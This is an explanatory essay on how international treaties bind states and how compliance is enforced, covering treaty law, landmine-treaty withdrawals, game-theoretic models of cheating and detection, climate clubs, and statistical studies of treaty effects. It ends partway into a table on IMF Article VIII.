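# Enforcement of International Agreements: Why States Keep Some Treaties and Break Others, and What This Means for AI

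## What a treaty binds states to do and how it can be enforced

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. States use treaties to end wars, lower tariffs, limit weapons, protect the environment and set up international organisations. About 3,000 treaties among several states and 27,000 between pairs of states were in effect when *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) reviewed the research on how well states keep their commitments.

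There is no world government or international police force to make states keep treaties. States still keep some treaties for decades and break or abandon others. Scholars disagree about how much of this difference comes from enforcement, which here means any consequence that makes a breach less advantageous to the violator, whoever imposes it. This disagreement matters for proposals to limit dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) by international agreement, because a state might gain a great deal by cheating.

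### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, sets out the general rules for making and leaving treaties. Negotiators first settle a text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless they choose another rule (Article 9). Adoption alone does not bind a state, because each state must consent separately.

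A state usually consents to a treaty in two steps. Its representative signs, and the state later ratifies by formally declaring to the other parties that it accepts the treaty. In most countries ratification needs a majority in the legislature, sometimes a large one. Signature alone is enough if the treaty allows it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified must still avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. The treaty enters into force on a date set in its text or when a condition in the text is met, often a minimum number of ratifications.

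The Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, followed this path. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed it on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. The United States, China and Russia never joined. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it (Article 34), so Russia does not breach the Ottawa Treaty when its army lays mines.

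Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the central rule of treaty law, which is that a treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". Under Article 27, a government cannot use its own national law to excuse a breach.

Governments also issue joint declarations, codes of conduct and statements of principle that they do not intend as law. Whether a document is legally binding depends on whether the states meant international law to govern it, not on its title. The wording is often the best clue. Koremenos (2014) cites the legal scholar Oscar Schachter's observation that readers often take vague or very general language as a sign that states did not mean to bind themselves. Treaties can also contain soft passages, which use "should" instead of "must".

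A state that ignores a political declaration may face criticism, but other states cannot invoke the law of treaty breach against it. Some scholars think it also does less damage to its reputation than a state that breaks a treaty. Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar whom Simmons quotes, describes treaties as "the complete pledge of a nation's reputational capital". That argument works only if other governments and the public regard a broken treaty as worse than a broken political promise. Ratification may also add credibility, because a government that has put political effort into getting a treaty through its legislature has shown that it probably means to keep it.

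### How a state can leave

Many treaties contain an exit clause, and a state that follows it leaves lawfully. A state can also leave if all the parties agree (Article 54). If a treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice (Article 56).

A serious violation by another party can also release a state from its obligations. Article 60 calls this a "material breach" and defines it as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may then suspend or terminate the agreement. If the treaty has more parties, the others can do so by unanimous decision, either towards the violator alone or among all parties. A party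 specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may suspend its own obligations if one state's breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament might under a disarmament treaty. Article 60 does not permit states to suspend humanitarian rules that protect people.

Article 62 sets strict conditions for relying on changed circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. It must also notify the other parties, who normally have at least three months to object (Article 65).

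Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, recently left the landmine treaty under its exit clause, which requires six months' notice. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study from the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes Finland's decision mainly to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics in light of the war in Ukraine.

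Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, because under the exit clause a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Its Foreign Ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen Russia's invasion and mass use of mines when Ukraine joined, and that the ban now restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* (2025) rejected the argument from changed circumstances, saying that Article 62 does not apply during armed conflict.

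Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, was less certain. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), he wrote that the war could arguably count as a fundamental change. But no international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the Vienna Convention entered into force, and Ukraine could not suspend the treaty immediately by its own decision. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, the treaty's members also concluded in December 2025 that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine remains bound. They responded by asking Ukraine to "further engage within the framework of the Convention". The five states that left the treaty lawfully are free to lay mines, so a state can fully comply with treaty law and still undo what the treaty achieved.

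### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

A state complies with a treaty when its conduct matches what the treaty requires, whatever the reason. A treaty is effective when it changes conduct or outcomes compared with what would have happened without it. A state can therefore comply fully with a treaty that has no effect, for example when the treaty requires only what the state already does.

Whaling supplies a real case. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly the amount that the industry wanted to catch. Compliance looked nearly perfect, as Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out, and the quotas changed almost nothing. (Even this record was partly false: evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data and may have substantially exceeded its quotas.)

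The whaling quotas lacked depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how much its members must change their conduct compared with having no treaty at all. A treaty's text alone may not reveal its depth. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, measured emission cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, notes that Russia had therefore already made very large cuts by the time it ratified, for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, use the word more broadly, also counting features such as monitoring and dispute settlement.

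A rule can also change behaviour even if most people break it, so a low compliance rate is weak evidence that the rule has failed. Most drivers exceed motorway speed limits, but they probably drive more slowly than they would without any limit. When the US state of Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months, according to figures Raustiala cites. Many of the fast drivers came from other states, perhaps attracted by the open roads, so the figures do not cleanly measure the limit's effect.

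Some scholars concluded from such cases that researchers should stop using compliance as a measure. Putnam (2019) calls that an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. Compliance matters a great deal when a single breach can cause the harm the treaty exists to prevent, because a general improvement in conduct is then not enough.

### Enforcement without a world police

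The simplest response to a breach is reciprocity, in which the other parties stop meeting their own obligations. It works where each state values what the others give, as in trade, and it can make an agreement self-enforcing, meaning that each party would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Retaliation also harms the state that retaliates, as when a retaliatory tariff raises prices for its own consumers. It can harm states that have done nothing wrong, too. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, quoted by Downs and colleagues, observed that withdrawing from a shared obligation often cannot be aimed at the violator alone. Reciprocity hardly works for human rights, since governments do not respond to torture abroad by mistreating their own citizens.

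Loss of reputation places less of a burden on other states. They trust the violator less the next time, and the violator bears most of the loss because there are agreements it can no longer make. Simmons describes research by Douglas Gibler which found that governments that broke an alliance were much less likely to form new ones during the rest of their time in office. But a bad reputation in one field may not carry over to another, and reputation has little effect where breaches are hard to see.

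Trade and financial sanctions are more forceful, but the states that impose them lose sales and investments. Every party benefits if somebody punishes the violator, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. In practice, large economies bear it. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who doubted the value of coercion, objected that only major powers can impose sanctions alone and that sanctions succeed mostly against weak countries.

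Powerful states can use the same pressure against a treaty. Between 2002 and 2006 the United States pressed other countries to promise never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and threatened to cut military aid to some of them. The promise conflicted with court members' treaty obligations. Judith Kelley, whose study Simmons summarises, found that members with a strong commitment to the rule of law tended to refuse. Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused, citing their earlier legal commitment, while Botswana made the promise.

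Members of an organisation can also expel a violator or withhold the benefits of membership. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that this is genuine law enforcement even though nobody uses physical force. They write in Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011) that these measures go well beyond shaming, citing the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an example. When a state is excluded, the remaining members lose its trade or contributions, and perhaps their ability to see what it is doing. Exclusion is also an empty threat if membership brings duties and few benefits.

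International tribunals have no police, but a ruling can establish that a breach took place and, in the WTO, can lead to authorised retaliation. A ruling also makes it easier for a government to back down, because conceding to a court looks less weak than conceding to a rival. Simmons cites an estimate that states comply with about 90% of WTO panel decisions. The parties pay for the litigation, and the losing state bears the burden of correcting its conduct. If it refuses, the burden of retaliating falls on the injured state.

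Pressure can also come from inside the violating state. Where national courts apply a treaty and are independent, citizens and companies can sue their own government, though they bear the legal costs and risks. Voters can remove leaders who break an agreement, but only if they learn about the breach and enough of them object to it. If the breach is popular, voters may reward the leaders for it.

Force is the most expensive and harmful way to enforce a treaty. The state that uses it spends taxpayers' money and risks its soldiers' lives, and civilians in the state it attacks suffer too. The United Nations Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the authority of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. A treaty violation alone is therefore rarely a lawful reason for war.

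These costs help explain why many treaties contain weak penalties or none. Guzman argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that stronger enforcement clauses raise compliance but also increase the parties' combined loss when one of them violates the agreement. Negotiators have to weigh one effect against the other. Some scholars treat breaches as calculated cheating, while others attribute most of them to unclear rules or a lack of means to comply. The two groups disagree mainly about whether deeper agreements can do without strong penalties.

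### Why a high compliance rate does not settle the matter

The best-known claim about compliance comes from the American lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote in *How Nations Behave* that nations, with few exceptions, respect the principles of international law and keep "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Raustiala shows that this is equally consistent with international law having no effect, although readers often take it as proof that the law works. If the rules merely describe what states already do, compliance will be perfect even though the law changes nothing. States also choose which treaties to write and join, so good compliance may show only that they chose ones that were easy to keep.

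The claim may not hold in every field either. Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun found that about 34% of alliance treaties over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. James Morrow studied eight areas of the laws of war, including prisoners, chemical weapons and conduct at sea, and found the treatment of civilians especially poor. Simmons reports both results.

An average also hides selective compliance, in which a state keeps the obligations that are easy to meet or closely watched and breaks or evades others. A state could score well by filing every report on time, attending every meeting and honouring nineteen provisions out of twenty, and still defeat the treaty's purpose by breaking the twentieth, the limit on weapons that the treaty was meant to impose.

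Researchers have studied treaty compliance in four ways. Theorists can work out when a state would benefit from breaking a treaty, given assumptions about what states want and know, though real governments may not reason that way. Statistical studies of many countries can show how common a pattern is, but they cannot easily separate a treaty's effect from the motives that led states to join. Experimenters can change one condition, such as the opportunity to punish, and observe the result, but their subjects are usually students or survey respondents rather than governments. Case histories draw on the decisions of real governments and can show why a state cheated or who detected it, but a few cases cannot show how often the same thing happens.

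## Game theory: when states keep an agreement that no court can enforce

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers use it to work out how much a state would gain by breaking a treaty, how heavy a punishment would cancel that gain, and why a state might refuse to join. These calculations assume that a government chooses to break a treaty because it expects to gain from doing so. In the early 1990s two American lawyers argued that most breaches do not happen this way.

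### Help and transparency instead of punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, presume that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule unless something forces them to reconsider it. The treaty usually suits their government's interests to some degree, since its own agencies helped shape the text. Most officials also feel obliged to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes call this a working assumption and say that no one could prove it by counting cases. They ask how a researcher would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

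If the presumption is right, most apparent breaches need an explanation other than cheating. One explanation is that treaty texts are ambiguous. For example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competitors, American trade lawyers devised an arrangement under which the Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales. The United States had imposed no quota, although the producers may well have expected one if they refused. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the arrangement broke the treaty.

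Other governments lack the means to comply. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers. That takes laws, inspectors, money and technical knowledge. Some governments cannot even meet reporting requirements. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts.

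Conditions also change after a treaty enters into force, and economies take years to adjust. An inspector who looks at a single moment may find a state in breach while it is still making a change it intends to complete.

Punishment would do little about any of these causes. Chayes and Chayes recommend better procedures for settling disputes about what a treaty means, technical and financial help for states that lack capacity, and transparency about what each party is doing. They also describe "jawboning", in which other governments and campaigners keep asking a suspected violator to explain itself and help remove each genuine obstacle, until the government has no excuse left and must either comply or openly defy the treaty. Scholars call this approach the managerial school because it treats a breach as a problem to manage.

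Chayes and Chayes also think other writers exaggerate the danger from free riders, states that benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. In their view, a state that gains more than it loses by complying will keep complying even if some others cheat. They accept that a treaty might collapse if enough parties broke it, or if a major power did so flagrantly.

Chayes and Chayes have thin evidence that deliberate violation is rare. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two centuries of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment became inconvenient enough to raise a serious question about keeping it. But Keohane could count only commitments that the United States had chosen to make. Some of the successes they describe also involved threats. Japan joined a moratorium on whaling when the United States threatened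 trade sanctions. It accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at sanctions and the other parties threatened not to hold their next conference in Kyoto.

### The school orchestra

Downs and colleagues, who belong to the enforcement school, answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn rather than Mahler.

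Governments may likewise choose treaties that need no punishment. This selection problem weakens Chayes and Chayes' advice more than their presumption, which they never claimed to have derived from compliance records. Even if governments don't need punishment in their current treaties, they might need it in deeper ones.

The two schools disagree mainly about what kind of problem treaties solve. In a coordination game, each party wants to do what the others do, as when ships use the same radio frequency for distress calls. Nobody gains by deviating, so the parties comply without the threat of punishment. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, yet if both break it, both end up worse off than if both had kept it. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument fails if prisoner's dilemmas are rare in the areas that matter. They also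 concede that nobody can observe governments' preferences directly.

Downs and colleagues therefore looked for deep agreements that had worked without enforcement, and found few. The main exceptions were the treaties that cut missiles and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War. They doubt that these treaties were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons no longer existed. They may be right, but this argument makes the theory hard to test. Whenever a deep treaty succeeds without enforcement, its defenders can reply that the parties had lost their reason to cheat.

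Known violations give a fairer test, because they come from treaties that left states something to gain by breaking them. Downs and colleagues point to deliberate breaches of the naval limits of the 1920s and the poor record of eleven international fisheries commissions. Rich countries were often the main violators of fishing rules, although they could have afforded to monitor their own fleets. These countries saw little reason to restrain their fishermen when other countries' boats would ignore the limits.

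Both schools cite oil tankers as an example. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but nobody could easily check what a captain did in mid-ocean, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments instead required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. Compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasise that the authorities could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Governments introduced the visible requirement and the threat of detention together, so we cannot tell from this case whether visibility alone would have secured compliance.

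Downs and colleagues, who belong to the enforcement school, accept that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they argue that governments know something about how to punish and don't know how to produce these other changes on demand.

### Why a deeper tariff cut needs a longer punishment

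Downs and colleagues illustrate their argument with a model of two states that each charge tariffs of 100% when they have no treaty. A treaty would require both to cut their tariffs by the same percentage. Each government does best if it keeps protecting its own industries while the other cuts its tariffs, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If one cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a set number of periods, during which both return to high tariffs.

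Whether this threat works depends partly on how much governments care about the future. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a government values a benefit in the next period at 95% of the same benefit now. This corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%.

The states must threaten two periods of punishment to support a tariff cut of 5%. Larger cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%. Both states might prefer a deeper treaty if each could trust the other, but neither would have a strong enough reason to keep it.

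The exact figures depend on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues assumed, so they do not estimate how far real governments could cut tariffs. But the pattern holds wherever the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperation. To deter cheating, a punishment must also make the violator lose at least as much as it gained. That gain may be more or less than the harm done to others, so retaliation that matches the harm may seem fair but be too weak to deter.

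### How quickly the other side must notice

The tariff model doesn't account for how long a breach can stay hidden. Harstad (2024) observes in *On International Cooperation* that a state that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. A standard version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much delay in detection an agreement can survive.

In each period, a state receives R if both states comply, T if it violates the agreement while the other still complies, and P after the agreement has collapsed, where T > R > P. The discount factor is δ. Suppose the other state notices a breach after L periods and then stops cooperating for good.

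A state that always complies receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A state that cheats receives T for L periods and P from then on. That is worth

T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L P/(1 − δ).

Compliance pays if the value of complying is at least as large as the value of cheating. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + δ^L P, and rearranging gives

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

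Each period of delay shrinks the left side by moving the punishment further into the future, and the right side grows as cheating becomes more profitable.

Take R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. If a violator receives T = 5, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. If it receives T = 9, the right side is 6/8, or 0.75.

| Periods before detection (L) | 0.9^L | Does compliance pay if T = 5? | Does compliance pay if T = 9? |
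|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.810 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.729 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.531 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 0.478 | No | No |

The agreement survives a delay of up to six periods with the smaller temptation and up to two with the larger one. Better monitoring can therefore save an agreement even if the punishment stays the same. The managerial school's call for transparency thus fits its critics' theory, although in this model transparency works only because a punishment follows. Chayes and Chayes think that the prospect of discovery can deter a state even without sanctions, by reducing what the state expects to gain.

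### When one breach is decisive

The calculation also assumes that punishment takes away everything the violator gained. A state that has secretly built weapons or acquired a technology may keep much of its advantage after the others find out. If such a state receives D per period after detection, the condition is the same as before, with D in place of P. In the example with T = 5, raising this payoff from 1 to 2 reduces the longest tolerable delay from six periods to three.

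If D is 3 or more, the violator is at least as well off under punishment as it was under the agreement. The others then cannot deter it by ending cooperation, even if they notice the violation after a single period. Patience makes violation more attractive here because a patient state gives more weight to the lasting gain. Normally patience favors compliance, because a violator would face future losses.

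Even an uncertain advantage can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose that a breach has a one in four chance of securing 9 per period permanently and otherwise leads to the collapse payoff of 1. After detection, the state receives an average of 3 per period, the same as it received by complying, and it also keeps what it gained before anyone noticed. A government that cares only about the average outcome would cheat. Each party also has reason to fear that the other will cheat first.

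Such an agreement can last only if the parties can detect a breach early enough to stop it from succeeding, or can impose a penalty much heavier than the end of cooperation. Carter administration officials applied a similar test to arms control. According to Chayes and Chayes, the officials wanted the United States to be able to detect significant attempts at evasion in time to respond effectively.

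### Why most states would rather stay outside

A state can also avoid a treaty's obligations by never joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analysed agreements that no outside authority can enforce, using one model in which states decide whether to sign and another in which they interact repeatedly. Barrett concluded from both that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource.

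An example with ten states shows the reasoning behind models of joining an agreement. Each state can pay 1 to act, for instance by reducing pollution, and each action gives every state a benefit of 0.4. A state that acts alone therefore loses 0.6, even though its action produces a total benefit of 4 across the ten states. If all ten act, each receives 4 and pays 1, so each gains 3 and the group gains 30.

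Suppose states first choose whether to join a treaty, and the members then act only if acting makes them better off as a group. Two members would each contribute 1 and receive 0.8, so they would not act. Three members would each contribute 1 and receive 1.2, a net gain of 0.2. The seven outsiders would each receive 1.2 and contribute nothing.

This group of three is stable because no state gains by leaving or joining. If one member left, the remaining two would stop acting, and the state that left would lose its 0.2. If a fourth state joined, it would get 0.6 (four benefits of 0.4, minus 1) instead of the 1.2 it gets outside. The ten states gain a total of 9, less than a third of what they could achieve together.

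The shortfall is worse when there are more states. With a hundred states and the same costs and benefits, the stable group still has only three members. All hundred states together would then gain 117, compared with 3,900 if everyone acted.

Models in which states can choose how much to do give similar results. In a common version, which Harstad sets out, each member cuts emissions further as the group grows, because it takes account of the benefit to every other member. The cost of membership therefore rises steeply, and a state that leaves saves all of it, while each remaining member reduces its effort only slightly. In a group of m members, staying pays only if (m − 1)/2 is at least m − 2, so the group can have no more than three members. This limit does not depend on how serious the problem is or how much it costs to cut emissions.

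Real treaties often have far more members than game theory predicts, a mismatch economists call the paradox of international agreements. One explanation is that large treaties require little of their members. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that every country may join a treaty while free riding continues, because they all agree to do too little, in which case full membership conceals the problem.

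Harstad offers a more hopeful explanation that depends on bargaining. A country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others can press it to accept a tighter limit at the next negotiation. Countries foresee this and invest less when a new negotiation is near. If one state refuses to join, the others may sign only a short agreement in the hope that it will join the next one. The short agreement reduces investment, which also harms the state that stayed out. Staying out therefore becomes less attractive, and a larger group can be stable. But this result depends on the order of events. Harstad notes that when other economists changed the timing so that the investment problem disappeared, they found small groups again.

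### Climate clubs

In the ten-state example, an outsider that joins a group already large enough to act gives up 1 and gains 0.4 from its own action, a net loss of 0.6. A penalty slightly above 0.6 on every outsider therefore makes joining the better choice for all of them. All ten states then act, and their combined net gain rises from 9 to 30. No state incurs the penalty, because none remains outside.

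Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, applied this idea to climate policy with a model that combines climate economics with countries' decisions about whether to join a club. Members reduce their emissions and impose trade penalties on non-members. In the model, the only stable groups without penalties reduced emissions very little. With small trade penalties, a large group was stable and reduced emissions substantially. Nordhaus compares the members' obligations to the dues of other successful international clubs, such as low trade barriers in trade agreements and shared burdens in defence treaties.

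A trade penalty may hurt little when only a few countries impose it. Suppose that in the ten-state example each member imposes a penalty of 0.1 on each outsider, at no cost to itself. Three members impose 0.3 on each outsider, which is too little to make anyone join. Seven members impose 0.7, which is enough to make the rest join. The treaty can therefore settle at three members or at ten, depending on how many join at the start. Barrett likewise argues that trade sanctions can turn the decision to join into a coordination game, in which each state wants to be a member if enough others are.

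Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, asks what a small group of countries could achieve if a broad agreement were impossible. In the model, a first tier of countries sets a price on carbon emissions, and all other countries must charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs. This gives first-tier countries a reason to raise their own price, because the others then have to raise theirs. The stable first tier is the United States and the European Union, and global emission cuts are four and a half times as large as without coordination.

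These results come from models in which governments weigh economic costs and benefits and carry out the penalties they announce. A real government might refuse to give in to a tariff out of national pride, or retaliate with its own tariffs. The models show that modest penalties could be enough if the threat is believable.

### Who pays to punish

States that leave the cost of punishment to others are free riders too. Suppose that nine of the ten states act and one stays outside. The nine would gain a combined 3.6 if it joined, so they would pay something for a threat that worked. But if the outsider refuses anyway, carrying out the threat costs the nine money and gains them nothing, except perhaps a reputation for firmness, so each would prefer the other eight to do it. Van Aaken and Simsek (2021), in *Rewarding in International Law*, describe this as a second-order prisoner's dilemma and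 conclude that retaliation generally works best between two states and against ongoing violations.

According to the folk theorems, a group of results in game theory, sufficiently patient players who expect to meet again can sustain any feasible outcome by threatening to punish cheats. Barrett argues that this threat can fail because, once somebody has cheated, all the parties may gain by forgiving the violator and restoring the agreement. A state that foresees this will not fear punishment. When three or more players can renegotiate in this way, they may be unable to sustain full cooperation. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders then takes heavy penalties, which are the least believable.

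A threat is more believable if the punishers benefit from carrying it out. Barrett gives the example of trade leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply. If some countries restrict a chemical, production may shift to countries outside the treaty, so the members protect themselves by refusing to trade in it with outsiders. Barrett thinks this is the main reason the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions were credible.

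Barrett also thinks negotiators should worry more about getting states to join than about getting members to comply. The most profitable breach is to act exactly as a non-member would, so a penalty large and credible enough to keep states in the agreement will also deter smaller breaches. This holds if the parties can see the breaches. Everyone knows whether a state has joined, but a member may cheat unobserved for years, so Harstad concludes that compliance can be harder to secure than participation.

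Leaders may not want strong penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders expect occasional moments, such as a recession, when a powerful industry will offer them a large reward for breaking a trade agreement. They therefore agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when the reward is large. Weak penalties would then reflect politicians' interests more than their countries' interests.

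Retaliation can also provoke further retaliation. Chayes and Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues quote, warn of "a long echo of alternating retaliations" after what may have been a minor or technical breach. A state that complied in good faith will see punishment as an unprovoked attack and may retaliate in turn. Mistakes are especially harmful when the punishment is permanent. If each period brings a 5% chance of a false alarm, an agreement enforced by permanent punishment will collapse after twenty periods on average, even if every state complies.

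Shorter punishments do less damage after a mistake. If R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, and the other side notices a breach after one period, two periods of punishment are enough to deter a state that would receive 5 by cheating. Deterring a state that would receive 9 takes four. Negotiators can therefore avoid the worst spirals of retaliation by limiting the punishment, but a more tempting breach requires a longer punishment, so a false alarm will do more damage.

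### Rewards in place of penalties

States can also make compliance more attractive by offering rewards, which van Aaken and Simsek define as improvements on what a state expected. A reward can come from the treaty itself, such as access to other members' markets, or from outside it, such as a payment. A state can receive it for joining or for complying later. The timing matters because a state that joins to collect a payment may have little reason to comply once it has the money.

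Rewards and penalties can both change a state's decision, but a reward usually leaves one state better off and none worse off, while a penalty always harms its target. Van Aaken and Simsek also draw on psychological research that found people respond differently to gains and losses. Whether a state sees a change as a gain or a loss depends on what it expected, so a state that has come to count on a payment will experience its withdrawal as a penalty. Van Aaken and Simsek do not think rewards can fully replace penalties, and suggest that the two may work best together. Exclusion from a treaty, for example, is more effective if the excluded state can earn its way back in.

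Someone also has to pay for rewards. In the ten-state example, each of the seven outsiders needs 0.6 to make joining worthwhile, or 4.2 in total. The three original members could pay 1.4 each, and each would gain 2.8 from the seven extra actions. But if one refused to contribute, the other two could pay 2.1 each and still profit, so each has a reason to let the others pay. States would also rather be paid to join than pay others to join, so some might hold out for an offer.

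Barrett similarly concludes that when an agreement has to enforce itself, payments alone hardly change what states can achieve, because the parties also have to make the rich countries keep paying. But payments can make threats acceptable. Barrett considers it fair to sanction a free rider, but not a country that has no interest in the problem or cannot afford to help solve it. If the members offer to cover such a country's costs, they can more reasonably penalise it for refusing.

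### Voters as enforcers

The models so far treat each state as a single decision-maker that only other states can punish. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai, whose theory Simmons summarises, also considers the state's own voters. Many treaties set up bodies that cannot punish anyone but do collect and publish information. Dai argues that this information lets voters see whether their government has kept its word and vote it out if they disapprove. The effect should be strongest when many voters want the treaty kept and when the monitoring gives them new information.

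This would ease the problem of who bears the burden of punishing, since voters can remove a leader without any other state acting. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the prospect of losing an election reduces a leader's gain from cheating from T = 9 to T = 5, the agreement can survive a detection delay of six periods instead of two. Pressure from voters would also explain how a treaty body with no power of its own could affect what governments do, which brings Dai close to the managerial school's faith in transparency.

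The mechanism is weaker where elections are not free or where groups that oppose the treaty dominate them. It is also weaker for a secret weapons programme, which would stay hidden from voters for as long as it stayed hidden from foreign inspectors. Simmons writes that Dai's theory helps to explain why liberal democracies are often better at keeping treaties. Chayes and Chayes are less sure that democracies are better at this. They cite a 1972 American court ruling that Congress may denounce a treaty if it sees fit and that the other branches of government can do nothing about it.

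## Statistical studies: do states behave differently after joining a treaty?

Researchers estimate a treaty's effect by comparing states that chose to join with states that did not, or by comparing each state's conduct before and after it joined. An ideal test would choose the members at random and compare the two groups some years later, but no government would agree to that.

Comparing members with outsiders, or members before and after joining, can mislead. Suppose 60 of 100 states already plan to cut their high tariffs, and only those 60 sign a treaty against high tariffs. A few years later, every member has low tariffs and every outsider has high ones, although the treaty changed nothing. If the 60 signed shortly before they started cutting, the before-and-after comparison would also make the treaty look effective. Differences in who chooses to join can also hide a real benefit. If governments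 with bad records sign to improve their image, members may look worse than outsiders even if the treaty restrains them a little.

Many researchers treat ratification as the event that should change behaviour. Simmons points out that this may understate a treaty's influence, because states that never ratified may adopt its norms too. Other researchers study only members, so they can learn what pushes a member to comply or cheat, but not whether members behave better than outsiders.

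### The dispute over Article VIII

One of the most detailed arguments about selection concerns a rule on foreign payments. Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) bars governments that accept it from restricting current payments, such as payments for imports. A government running out of foreign currency has a reason to break the rule, since it can save dollars by refusing to let importers buy them. Countries accepted the article at different times, so researchers can compare those that had accepted it with those that had not.

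Simmons made this comparison in 2000, adjusting for economic conditions and for the time since each country's last restriction. Countries that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The political scientist Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of this gap came from selection, because the countries that joined were already willing to keep their payments free.

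Von Stein adapted a model developed by the economist James Heckman, in which one equation predicts which countries join and another predicts which restrict payments. The model allows for unmeasured influences on both. If a government's enthusiasm for open markets makes it more likely to join and less likely to impose restrictions, the model should remove the influence of that enthusiasm from the treaty's apparent effect. Von Stein estimated the effect at 13 points, about half of Simmons' figure, and concluded that Article VIII had little power to constrain governments.

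Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, responded by changing one feature of the analysis at a time. The table gives their estimates with 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of effects that fits the data. The first four rows apply to a country one year after its last restriction. The last row uses a different method and applies to a country one year after it joined the treaty.

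| Method | Reduction in the chance of restricting payments (percentage points) | 95% interval |
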